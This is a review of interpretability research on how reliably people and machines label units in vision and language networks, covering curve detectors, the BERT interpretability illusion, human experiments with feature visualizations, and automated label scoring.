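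The curve detector study also covered just ten neurons, which took the team months instead of the week they expected. Synthetic tests are harder for a unit that seems to detect dog heads, although Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model to draw heads from different angles. Even among curve detectors, some labels were a matter of judgement. Cammarata and colleagues used one neuron in the next layer as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. It seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

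Looking at feature images can evidently lead researchers to labels they did not expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, perhaps to detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not predicted such neurons and at first found them confusing. The Chapmans' students, by contrast, reported the signs that everyday associations would suggest. The paper therefore partly answers the possible objection that researchers found curves because they were looking for them.

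Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret contributed to interpretable features.

### Structure too specific to be an accident

In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn defended the qualitative approach in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argued that mature sciences can rely on a few standard measurements because they have only a few hypotheses to choose between. A physicist in the 1800s listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, so even a careful comparison of the listed sources would not have found the right one. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at that stage, so researchers need rich observations that can suggest new hypotheses.

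They also distrust numbers that nobody has checked against examples. In their own group's work on training sparse autoencoders, one change to the method looked promising in summary statistics. The researchers saw that the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the resulting features.

To tell whether a striking observation is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of the instrument and must come from the thing under study. Hooke's cells meet this standard, and Olah and Jermyn argue that DeepDream pictures and the curve-shaped weights in InceptionV1 do too. Such evidence is convincing even if it was cherry-picked, since it would not matter if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull things before he found cells.

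I find this persuasive for the curve weights, where no regulariser or photograph stands between the reader and the network.

The argument is weaker for pictures that pass through more steps. Rorschach's blots have a perfect mirror symmetry that chance would never produce, but the symmetry comes from folding the paper. Olah and Jermyn similarly note that saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, can look highly structured because they mostly reproduce the structure of the original image.

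The signal of structure also supports a limited conclusion. Olah and Jermyn write that people could argue over how to interpret the curve weights, but that something is clearly there. A label is a stronger claim because it identifies what is there.

### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos had objected in 2020 that reliance on intuition had already produced illusory progress in some cases. Charles had thought of inkblots two years earlier, and they too compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test for the researcher. They also warned about hand-picked examples. If 2% of a network's 1,000 units happen to produce a clear picture for no interesting reason, a researcher can fill a paper with 20 convincing pictures.

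Olah and Jermyn's reply about Hooke works for claims that something exists, since one real cell is enough to show that there are cells. But a claim about how common something is, such as the claim that most neurons are understandable, requires showing the reader all the units or a random sample. *Feature Visualization* came with pictures of every channel in the network, although its examples of random directions were hand-picked.

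Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They used curves to show how a weak hypothesis can become a strong one. It is almost impossible to refute the claim that a neuron has something to do with curves. A stronger hypothesis, which could easily have failed, is that the neuron will respond more as an angle becomes rounder and will stop responding when the curve turns far enough.

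By that standard the curve study is a success, and Olah and colleagues also wanted claims about networks to be falsifiable. They pointed out that anyone who understands a group of connected neurons should be able to predict the effect of changing the weights. The two sides disagree mainly about the many units for which researchers have looked at the pictures but not run such tests.

### One neuron and several meanings

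Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed what can go wrong at that point. BERT is a language model, so they used sentences instead of photographs. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections and found the ten in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT's last layer.

In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meanings of songs. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events with dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

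The team then tested how common this was. They mixed three kinds of sets: the ten sentences that most activated a random neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, and ten drawn at random. Two people read each set and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
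|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Readers found patterns far more often in the top sentences than in random sentences, so the patterns were not just imagined. But they depended heavily on the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, a worse result for single neurons than Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had reported for images.

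The main cause is simple. The top sentence for a neuron is

argmax ⟨x, v⟩, over all x in S

where x is BERT's list of activations for a sentence, v is the neuron or direction, and S is the collection. A different S can have a different winner even though v stays the same. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for questions about songs, 7 for dated events, 6 for characters emptying their pockets and at most 5 for everything else (again, invented numbers). The top ten will be about songs on Quora, events in Wikipedia and pockets in novels. Each label describes its ten sentences correctly and the neuron badly. Pooling the collections wouldn't solve the problem, because the top ten would then all be about songs.

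This explains why the patterns change. To explain why patterns appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so sentences form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction will often come from the same cluster and resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. The four collections of sentences also occupy largely separate regions, so the clusters furthest along a direction differ between collections.

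Some unusual sentences rank in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric did so for 56 of the 768 neurons. In the Quora collection, the most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the team removed those sentences, and even when they removed the most distant 10%.

The readers also made errors. At least one of the two found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. One reader found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25 sets. The team suspected that some patterns came from an overactive imagination.

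Some of BERT's neurons do have a stable meaning, but the top ten sentences from one collection are a poor way to find them. The team sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one group to the next. In any single collection, this happened for between 23% and 30% of pairs of a word and a neuron, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would almost never produce that.

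Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several collections, and suggested looking for the same illusion in images. The DINOv2 unit that responded to Brazilian pictures in one search and to lamps in another looks very much like an example of this illusion. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later team searched a collection made up of many smaller ones, and checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. They also studied neurons that help predict a particular word, which are probably more consistent. They acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly on only one kind of text.

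### What a striking picture is evidence for

The top sentences for neuron 221 have the kind of structure that Olah and Jermyn describe. The structure is too specific to be chance, and it reflects how BERT arranges sentences, but it is a mistake to attribute it to the neuron. Following Olah and Jermyn's rule would prevent this mistake, because the rule requires a researcher to rule out every other source of the structure, including the collection the sentences came from. However, a reader who sees only one collection has no sign that it could be the source.

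Bayes' rule makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. To compare two explanations, A and B, of some evidence E, one can write it as

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The last fraction measures how strongly the evidence favours A over B. About a tenth of ImageNet's categories are dogs, so if a unit's response had nothing to do with dogs or anything that tends to appear with them, the chance that all nine photographs in its grid would show dogs is roughly 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Such a grid is overwhelming evidence against that explanation. But in the earlier example, every dog detector and 30% of fur detectors produced grids full of dogs, so the same grid favours "dog" over "fur" by a factor of only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. That is not enough to make "dog" the more likely explanation, because fur detectors were five times as common.

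A striking picture can therefore be very strong evidence that a unit responds to something, but weak evidence for a particular label. Olah and colleagues consider a synthesised image and a set of photographs together quite a strong argument for a label, because the image shows what causes the neuron to fire and the photographs show what it responds to in practice. Leavitt and Morcos would treat the label as a hypothesis until someone has tried to refute it. Their caution is better justified for a label such as "dog", which has an obvious rival in "fur". A curve has fewer plausible rivals, so the pictures may be enough.

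Cammarata and colleagues wrote that they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that a glance is usually enough to find the main function of a family of neurons. Months of tests then confirmed their first impression of the curve neurons. But the study can't show that a glance is usually enough, because the researchers chose these neurons for being easy to test. That would require knowing how often first impressions are confirmed by similar tests on neurons picked at random.

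## 2020 to 2026: experiments on how well people read feature images

A group in Tübingen, Germany, showed people feature images of units picked mostly at random and counted how often those people could predict what the units would do. The group tested a few dozen people at first and later more than 1,900.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1. In each trial of their first experiment, a person saw nine images that activated a channel very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range. They had to pick the photograph that activated the channel strongly and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing would be right half the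 time.

This is called a forced-choice task. Its advantage over asking for a label is that the network's behavior determines the correct answer, so the experimenter can tell when people agree but are wrong.

Ten people who knew about image networks took part. They were right 82% of the time with images synthesised by the method from *Feature Visualization*, 92% of the time with photographs, and close to chance with no images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them. People also gave their correct answers almost four seconds sooner with photographs.

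The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people and 80 channels, where accuracy was 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, as readers of research papers often do, accuracy was about 65% with a synthesised image and 73% with a photograph.

Ten of the 23 were experts, and they did no better than the others. This makes it easier to use outside readers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field, to reduce the influence of the researchers' own views on the ratings. Hand-picking also mattered less than critics had feared, since channels chosen for being easy to interpret were only slightly easier than random ones.

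The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argued that the test should measure how a network behaves on photographs, because that is what people want to know. They also found that the synthesised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped the synthesis early enough to match the photographs' activation, the resulting images showed hardly anything meaningful.

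The two test photographs come from opposite extremes of a channel's responses, so a reader with a roughly right label can still choose correctly. Suppose a channel responds to fur and a reader thinks it responds to dogs. If the photographs show a spaniel and a bridge, the reader will pick the spaniel and be right. A score of 92% therefore does not mean that people would label 92% of channels correctly.

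### Covering part of a photograph

A year later, members of the same group asked whether someone who has seen a unit's synthesised images can predict how its response changes when part of a photograph is removed. This question separates such labels better. If the images show what causes the unit to respond, as their defenders argue, the person should be able to make that prediction.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a unit. They placed a plain square on each copy, where it reduced the activation most in one and least in the other. People looked at nine feature images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Fifty online workers saw each kind of feature image, and two of the researchers did every version of the task.

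| Feature images shown | Online workers | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 68%.)

Synthesised images helped, but no more than photographs did. People who saw no feature images could still reach 60%, presumably because they guessed that units respond to whatever stands out in a photograph. Two rules that use no information about the unit, always keeping the main object visible and covering the less varied patch, each scored 63%.

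The same kind of correction that kappa makes for chance gives a sense of how much the images added:

(0.67 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.18

The images therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between what people could do without them and a perfect score.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often people chose the same copy. The average kappa was 0.33 between two people who had seen photographs, 0.14 between two who had seen synthesised images, and 0.28 between two who had seen no feature images. Some of this agreement must therefore have come from shared ideas about what matters in a photograph, as it did among the students in the Chapmans' experiments. Synthesised images seem to have led people to depart from those shared ideas in different ways.

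This experiment is stronger evidence about what people get from the images than about what the images contain, since a synthesised image may show the cause without readers being able to pick it out. The squares were all the same size, so they could not always cover the decisive part of a photograph neatly. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, and it varied a lot between units. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but for most units they were close to chance or just above it.

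### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

These experiments all used InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to read, because having more units makes it less necessary for one unit to respond to several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the original forced-choice task. They compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable weights and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

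People scored about 80% with photographs on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1. Synthesised images helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tried both. They helped more on a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input than on the ordinary version of the same network.

The researchers then tried slightly harder versions of the task on two of the networks. People saw the same feature images, but the test photographs were less extreme. In the mildest version, they came from around the 99th percentile of activation, so only about one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs, and it fell close to chance with synthesised images in a harder version. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder ones, so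 the researchers could not tell which units would remain readable.

This change might be unfair if a unit responds to one kind of image at the very top of its range and to another kind lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues thought it was fair because the distribution of activations had a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top. But a single hump doesn't rule the problem out, since the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to songs, dated events and emptied pockets could also have a smooth distribution if the three ranges overlapped. Even if a unit did behave this way, the reader would be no better off, because their label would describe the top few photographs and little else.

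### Why a synthesised image can mislead

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a unit's synthesised image has to reflect how the unit responds to photographs. They built networks with a component that distinguished photographs from synthesised images and changed a unit's response accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesised image showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

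Someone has to alter a network deliberately to produce this effect, so it is not evidence that ordinary networks behave this way. But it matters to a regulator who wants to use synthesised images to inspect a network supplied by a company.

For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a different check. Each unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 stands for one category, such as "cat", so there is no doubt about what it should respond to. They synthesised images for ten such units, ran them through the network, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those that photographs produced. They expressed the result as

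(r_synth − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_synth is the average correlation between a synthesised image and photographs of the same category, r_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same category, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means the network processes a synthesised cat much like a photographed cat. A score of 0 means that, in that layer, the synthesised cat is no more similar to a photographed cat than a photographed pizza is.

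The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that synthesised images do not explain how networks process photographs, and suggested that this might be why people do better with photographs.

The conclusion is fair as a claim about how the whole network arrives at "cat", but it is less clear that the images mislead people about the final unit. A synthesised image might have strange colours and textures that cause unusual activations in the early layers, and still correctly show that the unit responds to whiskers. The check also covered only units in the last layer. It measures how similarly the network processes an image and a photograph, so photographs pass automatically, and passing does not prove that they are good evidence for a label.

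Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what anyone can infer from extreme images alone. Suppose a reader knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and the two activations, f_max and f_min. The reader wants to predict the activation on some other image. Someone who always predicts the value halfway between the extremes can never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

According to the theorem, no method of using the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because every method is wrong by at least this much on some image for some possible unit with exactly those extremes.

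For example, suppose images differ only in brightness, and two units are both least active for black and most active for white. The first unit stays at its minimum until the image is mid-grey and then rises, while the second rises at once, reaches its maximum at mid-grey and stays there. Their extreme images can be identical, yet a mid-grey image activates the second unit fully and the first not at all. The theorem holds even if the reader knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as brightness increases.

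This is compatible with the experiments in which people beat chance, because the theorem is about the worst case and training may seldom produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how common they are. They also point out that the argument extends to a handful of top photographs, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthesised images. They still recommend synthesised images for exploring ideas about a network, but not for confirming those ideas.

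### Correct answers without the informative images

Borowski and colleagues admitted that they were often surprised when people chose the right photograph. Some participants explained that they had worked out which test photograph resembled the weakly activating images and chosen the other one.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people could score using this shortcut alone. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These should reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. If people needed to understand the unit to do the task, they would have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both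 scores are too far above 50% to be plausibly due to chance.

Ruling out a photograph this way takes some knowledge of the unit. If the images that activate it least all show corn, a person learns that corn does not activate it, but learns very little about what does. They could answer correctly without having any label in mind.

The shortcut also makes it risky to compare networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which suggests that ResNet-50 is slightly easier to read. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's control score, the order reversed. ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its control score, and ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own.

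That reversal depends on using subtraction. A network with a higher baseline also has less room to improve, and kappa's kind of correction takes this into account:

ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.58

ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.57

The two networks are equal on this measure. The control is good evidence that the original three-point difference meant little, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is easier to read.

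Another control gives a different reason to doubt the 50% baseline. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) showed people 24 photographs from one end of a channel's range and asked which of two other sets of 24 matched them. One set came from the same end and the other from the opposite end. People were right 96% of the time for a network trained on a million labelled photographs, 87% for a network of the same design trained on 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and still 68% for an untrained one.

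The untrained network's design included fixed filters that detect edges, so it was not completely random. But its channels had learned nothing, and people could still see what many of the photographs had in common. A reader who scores above 50% on a unit in a trained network may be seeing only the kind of similarity that an untrained network also produces.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

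Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from photographs with category labels, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The units came from sparse autoencoders, and the researchers chose ones that mattered to each network's decisions on a fixed set of 559 photographs. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

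For each unit, people saw a synthesised image, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap of each photograph. In the first task, they then clicked on a new photograph where they thought the unit would respond. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap that the person had not seen. Let p be the share of the heatmap that is no brighter than the clicked point, and m the share that is no brighter than the heatmap's average. The score is

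0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click scores 0.5 on a point of average brightness and 1 on the brightest point. If 80% of a heatmap is darker than its average, a click on a point brighter than 90% of the heatmap scores 0.75.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, but someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 in this example. This puts units that respond to a small area at a disadvantage, because most of their heatmap is darker than the average, so it can't explain why the networks whose units responded to smaller areas got the highest scores. A more serious worry is that a person might score well by always clicking on the main object. To know how much the feature images helped, we would also want scores from people who clicked without seeing them.

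In the second task, people described the unit in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement, using other AI models to measure similarity for both. Plausibility is how well a description matches the most active regions of the nine photographs. A description of an unrelated unit would score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are.

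| Network | Location (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People read ViT-B better than any of the four newer networks on all three measures. The networks that were easiest to read tended to have units that respond to a small, definite area. This makes sense, since a heatmap with one bright spot tells the reader where to look. (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for something similar when comparing individual units and found no reliable relationship.)

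Among the six networks Colin and colleagues tested, greater ability did not make a network easier to read. They also concluded that ability and readability are unrelated, but six networks are too few to show that. The correlation between plausibility and skill at dividing a photograph into its parts was −0.77, which would be a strong relationship if it held up in a larger sample.

The plausibility score measures whether a description fits the parts of the photographs that activate the unit, so "dog" and "fur" could both score well for the grid of nine dogs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not directly test whether a description captures the unit's behaviour.

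### What readers can do and how sure they feel

People can often tell which of two very different photographs will activate a unit, and they do it best after looking at other photographs. A researcher can use this skill to make a first guess at a label. It is much less reliable when the photographs are less extreme, or when people have to judge which part of a photograph matters.

Readers cannot always tell their good guesses from their bad ones. Borowski and colleagues found some sign that they can, since people were more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthesised images. But in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about DINOv2, even though they were worst at locating its units and agreed least about what those units were. Their descriptions of its units were also the second least plausible, after those for SigLIP. Across that study,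 confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and with agreement (0.30).

The DINOv2 result alone supports only limited conclusions. Average confidence differed by only 0.3 points between the highest and lowest networks, and without DINOv2 their order by confidence would roughly match their order by plausibility. When the researchers rescored the same clicks using a different kind of heatmap, SigLIP fell to last place and DINOv2 moved up only to second to last, so people's high confidence in their readings of DINOv2 was still misplaced.

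A likely reason is that readers judge their confidence by how clearly the images seem to belong together, without considering other labels that would fit as well. Forer's students were in a similar position when they rated his personality sketch. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people learned after every trial whether they were right, and several said this helped them find better strategies. A researcher who labels a unit and moves on to the next gets no such feedback.

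## 2017 to 2026: labels written by machines

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of units, and testing just ten curve detectors by hand took researchers months. Most units will therefore be labelled by a machine or not at all. Machine labelling also keeps a researcher's favourite hypothesis about the network from influencing the labels, although the labelling model may introduce biases.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

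In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled units without asking anyone to look at feature images. They combined several collections of photographs in which people had marked what each region shows. The combined dataset, Broden, covers more than a thousand concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours.

For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They marked the regions above that level (M) and compared them with the regions that people had marked for each concept (L):

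IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that M and L share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The program labeled each unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, if that IoU was above 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their area. But a high IoU is often impossible, because M always covers 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of positions, even a unit that is active only inside the concept scores 0.005/0.05, or 0.1.

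To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed online workers 15 highlighted patches per unit and asked whether the label described most of them. They counted only units that people had already managed to label. In the last layer they tested, workers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, workers accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of the human ones. The program did worse there mainly because Broden has few concepts that suit such simple units, and the program can't use a label that isn't in Broden. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

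A fixed list of concepts also limits over-reading. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together carry exactly the same information. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In the BERT study, people found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons. The comparison is loose because the networks were very different, but a person who can name anything that ten examples have in common has far more freedom to find a pattern than a program limited to a list.

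### Labels in free text

Later methods let machines write free-form descriptions too. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues published MILAN, a small network trained to describe the images that most strongly activate a unit. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activations on them and asked for a short explanation of the neuron. Researchers now do the same for image networks with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

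*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the model up to five top examples. The model must complete the phrase "this neuron activates for" in one short, specific sentence, with "no hedging". A model that follows these instructions will write a specific sentence even about a unit with no clear feature, so the label's reliability depends on the check that follows.

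### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers usually check a label by giving it to a scoring model, which may be the model that wrote it, and testing whether that model can use it to predict the unit's behaviour. They developed the main scores for language models.

| Score | What the scoring model sees besides the label | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a passage of text | how strongly each word activates the unit |
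| Detection | several passages | which passages activate the unit |
| Fuzzing | passages with some words marked | whether the marked words are the ones that activate the unit |

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper alternatives. They estimated that labelling a million units would cost about $200, and that scoring 100,000 labels would cost about $590 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation with the same model.

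Detection and fuzzing can usefully disagree. Suppose a unit responds to the word "bank" only in passages about rivers but is labelled "the word bank". The label may score well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right word, but badly on detection, because it also fits passages about money. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels fitted passages, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

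Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to images. They cut each photograph into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. A language model then worked out a label from the captions and activations for five photographs, and predicted the activations for ten others. The average score for one set of units was 0.35, and it fell to about −0.01 when they shuffled the captions, so the predictions depended on what the squares showed.

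Sixteen people also did the task for two units. The machine scored higher on both, with 0.66 against 0.51 for a "branches" unit and 0.88 against 0.63 for a "water" unit. Across 14 images, the machine's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Many of the machine's labels in the wider study were generic.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

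Generic labels are hard to catch with the most common human check, which is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, pointed out that this measures only recall. If we treat a label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, then

recall = images that activate the unit and fit the label / images that activate the unit

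precision = images that activate the unit and fit the label / images that fit the label

Their example is a unit that responds to pets. The test collection has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
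| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

(IoU here counts images instead of areas.) Someone who sees only the three top images has no reason to reject "animal", which has perfect recall. Like Forer's personality sketch, which fit everyone, the label succeeds because it is so general. Precision can favor labels that are too narrow, since "cat" has perfect precision but misses two of the three images that activate the unit.

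Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any measure of label quality. Each starts with a correct label and the list of images that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the images from the list, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random images until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A measure passes if its score nearly always falls. They tried 18 measures on units from vision and language models and on idealised units that match a concept perfectly. These are some of the results:

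| Measure | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | pass | fail |
| Precision | fail | pass |
| Accuracy (share of all images predicted correctly) | fail | fail |
| AUC (chance that the label ranks an active image above an inactive one) | pass | fail |
| Difference in average activation between images that fit and images that don't | fail | pass |
| Correlation, on top images plus a few random ones | pass | fail |
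| Correlation, on all images | pass | pass |
| F1 (a combined score for precision and recall) | pass | pass |
| IoU | pass | pass |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve were the only other measures that passed both tests. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a measure is good. A label that is too broad usually takes in related images rather than random ones, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost identical results with random additions and with real broader categories.

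Most failures happen because units are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that didn't, although fewer than one passage in 10,000 activates a typical SAE unit. Suppose a label fits every passage that activates the unit and 1% of the others. In a balanced test, it would make about one mistake in 200, so its accuracy would be 99.5%. But among a million passages, of which 100 activate the unit, the label would fit those 100 and about 10,000 others, so its precision would be about 1%.

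Simulation has a similar problem when researchers use top examples and a few random ones, as Bills and colleagues did, and Chiaburu and colleagues with photographs. The few random examples seldom include one that fits the label but doesn't activate the unit.

Labels can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's top examples described those examples well but missed many weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

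Some researchers test a label by generating new images from it and measuring the unit's response. This checks the label's precision, meaning whether images that fit it activate the unit, which the top images can't show. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tested machine-written labels this way for neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain. Images generated from the labels drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, against about 10% for random images. That is strong evidence that the labels describe something the neurons respond to, but a neuron could pass and still respond to quite different images, because the test leaves out images that don't fit the label.

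### Raters who are wrong 13% of the time

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tried to use human raters to measure correlation over all images. Online workers looked at images from across a unit's range and selected those that fitted the label. Checking one label on every image in the collection would have cost about $600.

The larger difficulty was that workers make mistakes. In a trial with clear labels such as "lizard", where the researchers knew the right answers, workers were wrong about 13% of the time. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images show a lizard and one worker judges them all:

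| | Lizard | No lizard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker says yes | 87 | 1,287 | 1,374 |
| Worker says no | 13 | 8,613 | 8,626 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 6% of the images that the worker selects show a lizard. If a unit is active for exactly the 100 lizard images, the label "lizard" is perfect, but the correlation between the unit's activity and the worker's answers is only about 0.21. A majority vote of three workers reduces the error rate to about 4.6% if their mistakes are independent, but about five in six of the selected images would still not show a lizard.

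This is the problem that Meehl and Rosen described for rare conditions, and Oikarinen and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to deal with it. With a base rate of 1%, two workers who both say yes raise the probability of a lizard to

(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

A third yes raises it to about 0.75. To do better, they replaced the 1% with a separate estimate for each image from the image-and-text model SigLIP. They also used SigLIP to choose which images were most worth showing to workers. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of checking 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

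The 1,000 labels came from five labelling methods, each applied to 100 random units in each of two networks. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. It used concepts from a fixed list to fit a unit's whole range of activations. Two methods that used large language models averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues thought these two methods focused too much on top images and varied more in quality from unit to unit.

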